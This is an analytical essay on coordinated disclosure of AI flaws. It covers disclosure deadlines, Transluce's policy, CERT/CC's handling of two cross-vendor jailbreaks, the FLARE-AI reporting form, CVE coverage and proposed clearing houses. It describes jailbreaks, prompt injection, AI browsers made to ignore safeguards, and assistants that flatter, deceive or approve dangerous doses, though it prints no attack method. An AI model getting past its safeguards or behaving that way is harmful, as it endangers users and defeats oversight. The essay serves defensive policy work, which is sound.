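Embargoed details may also leak through chatbots. A contributor to an open-source security mailing list, Openwall (2026), pointed out that maintainers now use chatbots to write fixes and advisories. If the companies behind the chatbots train on those conversations, other users might find the same bugs sooner. The contributor asked whether shorter embargoes would reduce this possible risk.

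Project Zero accepted the general argument. According to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026), the team now publishes a bug 90 days after reporting it, whether or not a patch exists. The limit drops to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. Project Zero also no longer waits an extra 30 days after a patch, because it now assumes that attackers can work out the bug from the patch almost at once.

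The first step is less strict than it sounds. Under the old rule, a bug that the vendor patched on day 47 became public on day 77. Now it becomes public on day 90, unless the vendor asks for an earlier date. Disclosure comes sooner than before only for vendors that take more than 60 days to patch. The 30-day limit will be a much bigger change. Even if a vendor patches a bug on day 29, the details will become public the next day, when few users are likely to have installed the update.

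Vendors told Project Zero that a sudden change would expose unfixed bugs and might make them neglect more severe bugs from other finders. Some might stop trying to meet the deadline. The researcher Marcus Hutchins, quoted in ITPro, expects maintainers to eventually "burn out and give up". These are good objections to moving quickly, and the staged dates partly answer them. But a vendor's workload doesn't make a secret bug any safer. If an attacker is likely to find the bug by day 40, that workload is a reason to get help or switch off the affected feature by then, because staying quiet until day 90 will not protect anyone.

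### What rules do Anthropic and OpenAI follow for other people's bugs?

Both companies use their models to find bugs in other people's software, so they have to set deadlines as finders. The March 2026 version of Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* gave vendors 90 days, with a possible 14-day extension, and 7 days for critical bugs that attackers were already exploiting. After a patch, Anthropic would generally wait 45 days before publishing full technical details.

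In November, Anthropic announced much shorter disclosure deadlines for bugs it reports on or after 1 January 2027. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* lists them as 30 days for high and critical severity and 45 days for everything else. The wait after a patch falls to 30 days. Anthropic will still negotiate a timetable for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure software.

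Project Zero refuses to vary its disclosure dates by severity, because a severe bug is no easier for an attacker to find than a mild one. That is true, but expected harm depends on the damage as well as the chance of discovery, and an overworked maintainer needs to know what to fix first. Anthropic's two limits help maintainers prioritize, but they also create a small incentive to underrate bugs. In March Anthropic said it would generally defer to the maintainer's view of severity. If it still does, a maintainer can gain 15 days by rating a bug as medium.

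Maintainers already have a long queue of vulnerabilities to fix. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 (about 12%), according to its public dashboard. Many of the reports are probably recent, so not all of the other 88% will miss their deadlines.

It is unclear how firmly Anthropic will enforce the new limits. Within weeks of the dashboard's launch, the security company VulnCheck noticed that ten findings were still unpublished after the 90-day deadline. In November, Anthropic gave maintainers another 30 days on serious bugs that were overdue. The extension may have been kind to volunteers, but it weakens the threat to publish at the deadline.

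OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no fixed deadline for publication. OpenAI usually publishes only when the vendor agrees. It may publish without consent if attackers are using the bug, if the vendor doesn't respond or act diligently, or if OpenAI considers publication essential to protect the public or itself. This policy suits cases where a conscientious vendor has a complicated repair to make. It puts less pressure on a slow vendor than a fixed deadline would, because it doesn't specify how quickly a vendor must act to count as diligent.

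OpenAI and Anthropic both expected AI to find many more bugs, but they drew opposite conclusions about how long vendors should have before disclosure. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) said that harder bugs might need more time and closer collaboration. Seventeen months later, Anthropic concluded that vendors had less time because bugs no longer stay secret for long. Both may be right about the facts, but when a bug needs more time to fix than it is likely to stay secret, the shorter limit seems safer if attackers can find the bug with the same tools. OpenAI may be reconsidering, since in October 2026 it asked maintainers how long disclosure windows should be.

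None of these deadlines applies to flaws in Claude or ChatGPT, so someone who reports such a flaw may have to wait longer than the 30 days Anthropic will allow other vendors.

### What if there is no fix to wait for?

Disclosure deadlines for ordinary software are set on the assumption that the vendor can use the time to repair the product. With an AI flaw, the vendor may only be able to filter some inputs or retrain the model without being sure that this will fix the flaw. Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tried to write rules for this situation in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, the first version of which is dated 27 August 2026.

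Transluce distinguishes security vulnerabilities from other flaws. It counts a flaw as a security vulnerability only if it is reproducible and widely agreed to be undesirable, malicious people could use it to cause concrete harm soon, and a specific, feasible fix exists. This covers conventional break-ins and a small minority of safeguard failures, such as universal jailbreaks. Transluce will generally tell the developer about such a vulnerability first and then publish within 60 days, unless both sides agree to wait longer and the developer is making a good-faith effort. It may also warn other developers whose systems could have the same flaw.

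For behavioural flaws such as flattery, deception, manipulation and harm to users' mental health, Transluce decides case by case whether to give the developer advance notice. It considers whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to apply it during the notice period, and whether secrecy would protect the public. If publication would help people choose a safer product and give attackers nothing useful, Transluce sees little reason to wait.

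Several exceptions apply to both kinds of flaw. Transluce may withhold details that would mainly help malicious people, such as instructions for making chemical or biological weapons, especially if the flaw is in an open-weight model that nobody can patch. It may also publish without advance notice to developers that retaliate against researchers or have no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour. A secrecy agreement may prevent it from following its usual practice.

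Transluce lists universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities, but it defines a security vulnerability as having a specific fix. If Google is right that jailbreaks take long-term work to fix, many of them would not meet that definition and would be judged case by case. The exception for dangerous information would probably keep the worst methods private either way. The 60-day promise is therefore most reliable for data leaks like EchoLeak.

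Transluce's exception for uncooperative developers could apply very widely. Piao and colleagues found that few of the policies that don't address AI include safe harbour, a promise not to sue researchers, so Transluce's rules would let it publish flaws in most of those vendors' systems without warning them. That gives vendors a reason to make the promise, but if a vendor could have fixed the flaw in two days, publishing without warning would expose its users to an avoidable risk. The exception is optional, so Transluce can still give notice when a quick repair is likely.

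### How much harm does waiting prevent?

One deadline can't suit every AI flaw, as a comparison with invented numbers shows. Suppose a few attackers already know about an unpublished flaw and cause 1 unit of harm a day. Publishing the flaw lets more people try to exploit it, and attempts rise to 4 a day. Each attempt causes 1 unit of harm unless the victim avoids it. The vendor has no fix for 90 days.

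| What the finder does | Attempts a day | Harm that people avoid | Harm over 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the flaw secret | 1 | None | 90 |
| Publishes, and warned users can protect themselves | 4 | 90% | 36 |
| Publishes, and the victims cannot protect themselves | 4 | None | 360 |

The same publication reduces the harm by more than half in one case and quadruples it in the other. If publication multiplies attempts by *m* and people avoid a share *a* of the harm, publishing is better when

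*m* × (1 − *a*) < 1.

When *m* is 4, people have to avoid more than 75% of the harm, which is difficult. Users who could disconnect their email from an assistant might avoid that much if they all heard the warning, but many won't hear it.

Flattery is different because it does harm in ordinary use, without an attacker. Publishing the fact that an assistant praises ruinous business plans gives nobody a new way to cause harm, so *m* stays at about 1 and any harm that people avoid lowers the total. Even if only one user in five takes the warning seriously, the total falls from 90 to 72. A finder might reasonably give the vendor a few days to check the evidence, but a 90-day embargo would mostly protect the vendor's sales.

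The potential victims of a weapons jailbreak can't avoid any of the harm, so *a* is zero and every additional attempt adds to the harm. Publication could help only by getting the flaw fixed sooner. If it shamed the vendor into a complete repair on day 20, the total harm would be 80, slightly less than the 90 from three months of secrecy. But if the vendor repaired the flaw privately by day 30, the total would be only 30. As with ordinary software, threatening to publish works better than publishing if the vendor believes the threat.

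Even these figures understate the risk of publishing the most dangerous jailbreaks, because the harm might be a single catastrophe that no later fix could undo.

Prompt injection usually falls between the two. Attackers can use the details, but customers can often turn off the AI system's connection to email or the web. It is therefore the AI flaw best suited to a fixed disclosure deadline, with a warning to customers as soon as anyone starts exploiting it.

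Nobody knows the values of *m* and *a* for a particular flaw, and the harm from a secret flaw is especially hard to observe. But a finder can often judge whether the people at risk could act on a warning, which is more important.

### Can a finder publish only part of it?

A finder can announce that a flaw exists without explaining how it works. In July 2025 Google Project Zero began a trial of publishing the vendor, product, report date and deadline within about a week of each report. For example, its *Reporting Transparency* listed a bug in Apple's macOS Frameworks, reported on 30 October 2026 with a deadline of 28 January 2027. Willis (2025), who announced the trial, explained that companies that build a supplier's code into their products often receive fixes late, and that with early notice they know to ask. He expected little benefit to attackers, since everyone already knows that complex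 software has bugs.

A public notice that an AI flaw exists, without details, is more useful to attackers when the flaw is hard to find. FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 cheaply, so attackers would have learned little from an announcement that one existed. If a model had withstood much more expensive searches, they would learn from the same announcement that a longer search could succeed. Ordinary users can also do less with a notice that lacks details, although a company choosing between two models might find it useful to know that one vendor had left a jailbreak unfixed for six months.

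Vendors can dismiss a claim without details as theoretical, which is an old weakness of this approach. A cryptographic hash can help with part of the problem. It is a short fingerprint of a document from which nobody can practically recover the text. Anthropic publishes a hash for each bug in its ledger and reveals the details later, when anyone can check that they match. Barton-Cooper could have posted a hash of his email to xAI on the day he sent it and later shown an independent expert exactly what he had reported. The expert would still have to test the jailbreak, because the hash would not show that it worked.

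Staged release discloses a flaw to progressively larger groups. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes a plan that OpenAI proposed after a two-month response to flaws in PHP, the language behind many websites. The maintainers and their technical partners first confirm the bug and test a fix. Organisations that protect many users are told next, followed by governments and a wider group of operators. Everyone else gets guidance after the patch comes out. Maintainers decide who is told early, and the participants reconsider the timetable if the bug leaks, attackers use it or the repair stalls.

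Telling some parties about a flaw early works well when they have something to prepare, such as a filter or an adapted patch. Business customers of an email assistant, for example, could switch off a risky connection before a prompt injection flaw became public. Most customers have no similar step to take against a jailbreak that extracts weapons information, so there is little reason to tell them early. Every extra recipient could also leak the flaw. Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports with third parties because it has seen sharing lead to leaks and slower patches.

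A finder can also give the vendor some test cases and keep the rest. Transluce may hold back some attack strings to check whether a fix covers the wider problem. Suppose a finder has 200 prompts that make an assistant approve dangerous doses, and gives the vendor a random 150 of them. After the fix, none of the 150 works, but 30 of the 50 withheld prompts still do. The vendor has evidently blocked the prompts it was given and left most of the flaw in place.

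Withholding test cases gives the vendor less evidence, so the finder has to share enough of them to show the pattern. The withheld prompts also become less reliable as tests once the finder runs them on a hosted model, because they pass through the vendor's servers and the vendor could then add them to the filter. A careful finder would use a few at a time and write new ones.

### When is it right to publish at once?

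The case for immediate publication is strongest when a behavioural flaw is hurting users now, they can avoid it, and the vendor will not fix it soon. Suppose the health assistant answers 1,000 questions a day about doses and approves a dangerous dose in 2% of its answers. Over a 90-day embargo, it would give 1,800 dangerous answers. A hospital that heard about the flaw today could stop using the assistant immediately, and attackers would learn nothing of value.

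Even here the finder might be wrong, for the same reasons that AI failures are hard to reproduce. The vendor might also be able to block most of the dangerous answers overnight. Two or three days' notice would allow for both possibilities, though in this example the system would give 40 to 60 dangerous answers in that time. Publishing with no notice makes sense when the evidence is solid and the vendor has refused to act, or when the flaw is already public.

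Project Zero's argument for releasing unfixed bugs doesn't justify publishing a jailbreak. The team reasons that its reports usually describe only one part of an exploit chain, and that anyone skilled enough to build the rest could manage without them. Anand's 30-minute exploit has weakened that argument for ordinary software. The argument hardly applies to a jailbreak, because the published prompt may be the complete attack and anyone can paste it into a chat.

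### When should the method stay secret for good?

Suppose a jailbreak gets an open-weight model to give real help with making a pathogen. The developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, so no future patch will make the method safe to publish. The possible victims can't protect themselves, and the researchers who need the details to build better safeguards can get them privately. Publishing the method after a disclosure deadline, however long, would therefore only let more attackers use it.

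Permanent secrecy also has a drawback, because a vendor could call any embarrassing flaw too dangerous to discuss. The finder can keep some pressure on the vendor by publishing the model's name, the date of the report and the vendor's response while withholding the method. The finder should also check periodically whether the method is still secret, because once it is circulating widely, withholding it mainly keeps it from people trying to defend against it.

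## Who coordinates when one flaw affects many AI systems?

In early 2025, two people each reported a jailbreak to CERT/CC, which described both in *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). One jailbreak worked on ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral's chatbot, and the other worked on all of these except Meta AI. Each used almost the same wording on every service it affected. If either finder had told only OpenAI, the other companies would have had no particular reason to look for the problem.

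No organisation is responsible for notifying everyone affected by an AI flaw. CERT/CC does this for some security flaws, several large developers have agreed to share information among themselves, and the US government has a new clearing house for software bugs. Otherwise, whoever finds the flaw has to notify those affected.

### Why do flaws carry over from one product to another?

Many AI products are built on another company's model. Cursor, for example, offers Claude, so a weakness in Claude may also be a weakness in Cursor. The model's maker can often fix the flaw for everyone, but the companies that built on the model still need to know about it, because they may be using an older version or have to change their own filters. Lauren McIlvenny leads the AI incident team at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which also runs CERT/CC. In *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical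 Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, she points out that someone who finds a problem in one system isn't checking every other vendor for the same weakness.

Flaws also carry over between models that different companies built separately, as the two jailbreaks did, probably because developers train their models on much of the same public text and teach them to refuse requests in similar ways. These models share no component that one company could repair for the rest, so each company needs its own fix.

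Products can also share a risky design. In mid-2026 the security company LayerX described a way to make several AI browsers, including OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, ignore their safeguards. LayerX says the companies responsible have fixed the problem (Knight, 2026, *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly*).

A flaw in one model doesn't always exist in others. FAR.AI, for example, tested four leading models with public techniques and found universal jailbreaks in only two. A finder who wants to know which vendors to warn therefore has to test each product. That takes more accounts and money, and testing a jailbreak usually means breaking more usage policies.

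*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that filling in the forms to report one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. The finder gets little in return for the later reports, because most of the credit comes from the first.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flaw affects 12 vendors and each report takes the finder 10 units of effort. The first report brings credit worth 50 units, and each later one brings only 5. The finder gains 40 from the first report and loses 5 on each of the others. If each of the 11 later reports would prevent harm worth 20, sending them all would prevent 220 units of harm for 110 units of effort, but would leave the finder 55 worse off. If a shared form reduced the effort for each later report from 10 to 1, the finder would gain 4 from each and would have a reason to send them all.

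The vendor that receives the first report could warn its rivals more easily, since it already understands the flaw. But it has little reason to, because its staff would spend time helping a competitor and it would give up the advantage of having the safer product. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness. Sharing could still benefit a vendor, since others may warn it in return and a disaster involving one company's model could bring restrictions on all of them.

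### What did the FLARE-AI survey find?

Before designing their reporting form, Longpre and colleagues compared twelve existing systems. These belonged to developers, security bodies such as CERT/CC and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and databases of AI failures. One, from the OECD, was a proposed framework without a public form. Between June and August 2025 the researchers also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Most of the organisations were in North America or Europe, and 12 of the experts worked at the same universities as some of the researchers. The results are therefore a better guide to what well-connected researchers need than to the problems a user in, say, Nigeria would face.

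The first of the five problems they found was that finders did not know where to report flaws. Many AI researchers had never heard of OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels, and even fewer knew about CERT/CC. Finders were also unsure what would happen to a report. Only three of the twelve reporting systems accepted anonymous reports (Anthropic's HackerOne form, CERT/CC and the AI Incident Database), while nine offered some route to publication.

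The systems also differed in what they accepted and used incompatible categories, so recipients could not easily combine their records. The forms varied in how much they asked for. OpenAI's form on the bounty platform Bugcrowd had 7 fields, and the one for ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI, had 53. A short form can still collect a good report if the finder writes a careful description. But most of the forms asked only for the model's name, or left the finder to add other details in a free-text box. Developers told the researchers that they also need the model's version, the user's location and whether the user reached the model through a website, an API or another company's product.

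The fourth problem was that reports were rarely shared. Eight of the twelve systems had some process for sharing reports or coordinating disclosure, but this doesn't show that anyone uses those processes. Only the CERT/CC and Google forms included a question about the finder's plans to publish, although recipients said they needed this information to decide which reports to handle first.

Finally, finders got almost no guidance about evidence that is illegal to possess. If an image generator produces sexual images of children, saving one to attach to a report may be a crime. Only the AI Incident Database addressed this in its form.

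The experts disagreed about the remedy. Finders wanted a short form, while the people who receive reports wanted much more detail.

### How does the FLARE-AI form work?

FLARE-AI is an attempt to satisfy both groups with one form that changes as the user fills it in. It begins with three yes-or-no questions:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could someone with bad intent use it?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

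If the answer to the last question is yes, the process stops and directs the user to the proper authorities. Otherwise, the answers to the other two questions determine which of four types the report falls into.

| | No harm yet | Harm has happened |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone could use it maliciously** | Vulnerability | Security incident |
| **No malicious use** | Hazard | Real-world incident |

The health assistant that approves dangerous doses would count as a hazard until a user took an overdose, and as a real-world incident afterwards. This at least provides a way to file a report that, as noted earlier, fits neither of OpenAI's channels.

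The user then identifies the product or selects "unknown", and may leave contact details. They next select the kind of harm and describe what happened. The form has separate severity ratings for individuals and for society, because some of the academics consulted pointed out that flattery might look minor in one conversation but be serious across millions. The user can also add evidence, steps to reproduce the flaw and plans for publication. Only six answers are compulsory, but a thorough finder can fill in up to 30 fields. One optional field is a session identifier, which lets a vendor look up the original conversation in its logs. For a failure that occurs in 2% of conversations, that could save the engineer a lot of testing.

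In the eighth and last step, the user can download the report and send it personally, or choose who should get it. FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the earlier answers, such as the developer of the named model, CERT/CC for a security flaw, and an incident database if someone has been harmed. The report is in JSON-LD, a format that labels each piece of information so that other software can recognise it. A recipient's system can pick out the model name or the severity without anybody retyping it, and FLARE-AI can convert the report into the layout that CERT/CC uses. The website does not keep a central store of reports.

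When FLARE-AI launched on 1 July 2026, much of this last step was still a demonstration. Zhu and colleagues said that only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly; for the rest, the site prepared a file and a list of recipients. Vendors take part voluntarily. Security researchers tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had found before, which helped the designers fix confusing terms and add missing options. The designers have not yet measured whether the form leads people to report more flaws or vendors to fix them sooner, and they gave no figures for its use.

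The form also relies on the finder to name the affected systems. Someone who has tested only Claude will probably name only Claude, so the developers of other affected systems may not hear about the flaw. Somebody has to test other products to find out which of them have it.

### What does CERT/CC do with an AI report?

That testing is part of what CERT/CC offers. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*, the Software Engineering Institute decided in the summer of 2023 that AI needed its own incident specialists and set up AISIRT, the team McIlvenny leads. Reports reach CERT/CC through an online platform called VINCE, either directly or through FLARE-AI. Staff from CERT/CC and AISIRT review each AI report and, if they think it warrants action, contact the affected developers and the companies that build on their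 models. They can then issue CVE identifiers and publish a vulnerability note, CERT/CC's public advisory.

For the two jailbreaks from early 2025, CERT/CC notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on 6 March, Meta on 18 March, and X, which then ran Grok, on 8 April. It published its note on 25 April, which gave the first five companies 50 days to respond but X only 17. The note also listed Microsoft's Copilot as affected but gave no date for notifying Microsoft.

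Only DeepSeek provided a statement, which called the first technique "a traditional jailbreak attack" and not a vulnerability in the system's architecture. CERT/CC then recorded DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by that jailbreak, although the same note lists DeepSeek among the services on which it worked. The entry probably reflects the company's view that a jailbreak isn't a vulnerability, but a reader could easily mistake it for a test result.

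CERT/CC marked the other six notified vendors "Unknown" for both jailbreaks. Elsewhere in the note, it wrote that various vendors had made statements and changed their services to block the attacks. Some may have made changes without telling the public, but the note doesn't show which ones.

OpenAI had been more forthcoming a few months earlier. Christopher Cullen, who wrote both notes for CERT/CC, published one in January 2025 about a different jailbreak that affected only ChatGPT, and OpenAI supplied a statement thanking the finder. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but the earlier model may explain the difference. A company named alone in an advisory takes all the embarrassment if it says nothing, whereas one of eight can expect readers to blame the industry. Coordination warns more vendors, but it may also reduce the reputational loss, *R*, that each one faces for ignoring the warning.

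The note still gave both finders public credit, put the notification dates on record and let readers see which vendors had stayed silent, none of which a private email to each company would have done.

### When can an AI flaw get a CVE identifier?

In its machine-readable copy of the note, CERT/CC lists its own reference number, VU#667211, and no CVE identifier for either jailbreak.

An AI flaw can get a CVE identifier when it breaks the security policy of an identifiable product. CVE Numbering Authorities issue the identifiers, each for its own set of products, and MITRE handles disputes. Microsoft could therefore assign EchoLeak's identifier itself. Longpre and colleagues designed their reports so that finders can submit prompt injection, model extraction and poisoned training data to the CVE catalogue as ordinary security vulnerabilities. They also write that the catalogue contains only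 two entries related to machine learning. That count is too low, since EchoLeak has an identifier and so do flaws in Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Claude Code.

Jailbreaks fit less well in a vulnerability catalogue, because people disagree about whether they break a security policy. Unlike a buffer overflow, which a program either has or doesn't, a jailbreak may work only some of the time. If a model refuses a request 98 times and complies twice, whoever writes the catalogue entry would have to decide how many failures make the model vulnerable.

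Any flaw in a hosted service is also hard to catalogue. A CVE entry normally lists the version that contains the fix, but a hosted chatbot may show no version number, and outsiders can't compare the service before and after a repair. Microsoft issues identifiers for such flaws anyway, but a vendor that prefers not to can usually give the reasonable excuse that its customers have nothing to install.

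When several vendors have the same flaw, someone also has to decide whether to give it one identifier or several. A single identifier for the technique would make it obvious that the vendors share a flaw, but the entry would stay open until the last vendor had blocked the technique. Separate identifiers would record each repair properly but make it harder to notice that all eight chatbots had failed in the same way. CERT/CC's note is a decent compromise because it uses one number and lists a separate status for each vendor.

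Leaving the jailbreaks out of the CVE catalogue probably did little harm to the staff who install patches, since they had no patch to install. The omission matters more to customers, because a hospital that searched the catalogue before choosing an assistant would have found neither jailbreak.

### Who else passes warnings on?

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body behind the draft severity scale, has arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members, which include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. This is the most direct answer to the problem of rivals not warning each other, because a member that shares information can expect some in return. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want members to use the agreement to exchange data on jailbreaks and ways to block them, and to publish how much they use it. Until members publish this, outsiders can't tell whether the agreement has prevented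 anything. Warning companies outside the forum about a shared flaw requires another channel.

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for independent testing of AI models. Its requirement 5.4 obliges evaluators, the organisations that test other companies' models, to publish a responsible disclosure policy and follow it. Transluce wrote its policy to be consistent with this requirement, and the policy allows it to warn other developers about a shared flaw. The requirement applies to evaluators, so it doesn't oblige vendors to respond to their reports.

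The US government's scheme is much larger but has a different purpose. Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, directed the Treasury to form a voluntary "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse is to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, confirm them and help distribute patches (Federal Register, 2026). The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) noted that the order gave little detail about how this would work.

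The clearing house opened in July under the name Gold Eagle. A White House official said it would stop participants from wasting resources by "fixing or scanning for the same vulnerabilities" (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*). The White House declined to name the companies taking part. It said Gold Eagle had already begun to collect reports from several industries and coordinate their validation (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026, *White House Launches GOLD EAGLE AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*). Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government had promised too much but agreed that the scheme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

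Gold Eagle is a clearing house for bugs that AI finds, mostly in ordinary software, and the order does not mention flaws in how AI models behave. EchoLeak might qualify because it leaked data from a software product, but a jailbreak probably would not. Officials evidently care about such flaws, since the government restricted Claude Fable 5 because of a jailbreak ten days after the order.

Gold Eagle discloses the vulnerabilities through VINCE, CERT/CC's platform, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, so VINCE now carries both kinds of report. If the government later extended Gold Eagle to model behaviour, it would already have a link to people with some experience of jailbreaks.

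| Arrangement | Who can report | Which flaws | Who hears about them |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLARE-AI | Anyone | Almost any AI flaw | Recipients the finder chooses, if they take part |
| CERT/CC | Anyone | Security vulnerabilities, including some jailbreaks | Vendors that CERT/CC contacts, then the public |
| Frontier Model Forum | Members | Those that members agree to share | Other members |
| Gold Eagle | Participating companies and agencies | Software vulnerabilities | Software vendors, operators and government agencies |
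| Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposal | Users and researchers who pass an identity check | Jailbreaks | All affected developers and relevant governments at once |

### Would a clearing house for jailbreaks work?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent organisation to do for jailbreaks roughly what CERT/CC does for software. It would take reports year-round and check who had sent them. It would grade each jailbreak against a rubric written with input from all the leading developers, and outside specialists would judge whether answers that seemed dangerous really were. It would then notify every affected developer at once, under a limited embargo, and help them exchange data for training classifiers. Afterwards the finder could publish with credit and would receive a bounty from a fund that developers paid into. The organisation would also publish the number of jailbreaks, their severity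 and how long each developer took to fix them.

Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) had already proposed something similar, a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass standard reports to everyone concerned. FLARE-AI grew out of that work. In Barton-Cooper and Gleave's version, staff would judge the reports as well as forward them.

A clearing house's most valuable job would be judging reports. A trusted one could have tested the jailbreak that Barton-Cooper reported to xAI and announced that it worked, without publishing the method. In the earlier model, that would have raised *p* and given xAI more reason to act. The finder would also need to write only one report.

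A clearing house would also hold a collection of working attacks that criminals and foreign governments would want. FLARE-AI avoids most of this risk by not storing reports, but an organisation that tests jailbreaks and hosts training data has to store that material. Warning many vendors at once adds to the risk. If each of eight vendors has a 2% chance of leaking a method during the embargo, the chance that at least one does is about 15%. The clearing house could reduce this risk by sending full details only to developers whose models failed its tests, and by deleting material it no longer needs. For the few most dangerous biological jailbreaks, it might be wiser to tell vendors one at a time, starting with those whose models give attackers the most useful answers.

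Vendors might also decline to take part. In 2025, six of the seven that CERT/CC contacted declined to comment. A clearing house could still publish a vendor's name and the date of the warning. That would put some pressure on a company with a reputation to protect, but little on one that has never claimed to have strong safeguards. If developers pay for the bounties, they can threaten to stop paying when they dislike a grade. Some may also worry that what they share will later appear in a lawsuit. Mondaq notes that companies considering Gold Eagle already have questions about liability and confidentiality.

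Someone has to decide how serious each jailbreak is. Developers benefit from low severity grades and finders from high ones, and the independent panel that Cattell and colleagues proposed for disputed reports would face the same pressures. A shared flaw needs more than one grade, because a method that works equally well on two models may get detailed help with a pathogen from the stronger one and harmless nonsense from the weaker one. CERT/CC described the 2025 jailbreaks as low in severity on their own but thought the number of affected services increased the risk. That is sensible as a general warning, but each vendor would need a grade for its own product before deciding how fast to act.

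The published statistics could mislead readers in a similar way. If ten times as many people test ChatGPT as test a smaller rival, they may find more jailbreaks in ChatGPT even if it is safer. The clearing house would have to report how much testing each model had received, or run the same tests on all of them, as FAR.AI did.

Large numbers of weak reports are perhaps the most immediate danger. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI testing company Humane Intelligence, told Knight that reporting schemes must handle many trivial submissions and need backing from credible organisations. Security researchers gave the designers of FLARE-AI a similar warning. Slightly different prompts can produce what look like hundreds of separate flaws, so the researchers suggested software that would group reports by meaning. This would help with duplicates, but an expert would still have to check one report from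 each group.

Congress may back a coordinator. In June 2026, three members of the House introduced a bill that would require the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, to write standards for reporting AI flaws and keep a central database of them. Some of FLARE-AI's designers advised on the bill. Developers would find it harder to defund a public agency than a body they pay for. But a government database would be an obvious target for attackers, and some finders abroad might not want to report to it.

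For now, it makes sense to start with jailbreaks that would do limited damage if they leaked. CERT/CC already accepts reports of these, and more staff to test them on different vendors' systems would help immediately. CERT/CC would learn how often vendors reply and how well it keeps secrets before anyone trusted it with the most dangerous jailbreaks.

### What does EU law require vendors to report?

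Several European laws require companies to report problems, but these duties begin later than the point at which a finder would normally report a flaw. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to tell national authorities about serious incidents, such as a death or serious harm to someone's health, usually within 15 days. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so this duty will have little effect before then. Article 55 already requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

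The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices. Since 11 September 2026, it has required manufacturers to send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product. The law mostly doesn't cover chatbots that people reach only through a website. Under the separate NIS 2 Directive, operators of important services, such as energy and cloud companies, must report significant incidents.

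All of these duties fall on companies, and they generally apply only after harm or an attack. A finder who notices that the health assistant approves dangerous doses has no duty to tell anybody, and the vendor would not have to report the flaw as a serious incident if nobody had yet taken such a dose. The reports also go to authorities, which might not alert other vendors. An exception starts in December 2027, when the Cyber Resilience Act will require a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component to tell whoever maintains it. That could help when one company's product contains another's model, but it won't require OpenAI to tell Google about a jailbreak that works on both companies' models.
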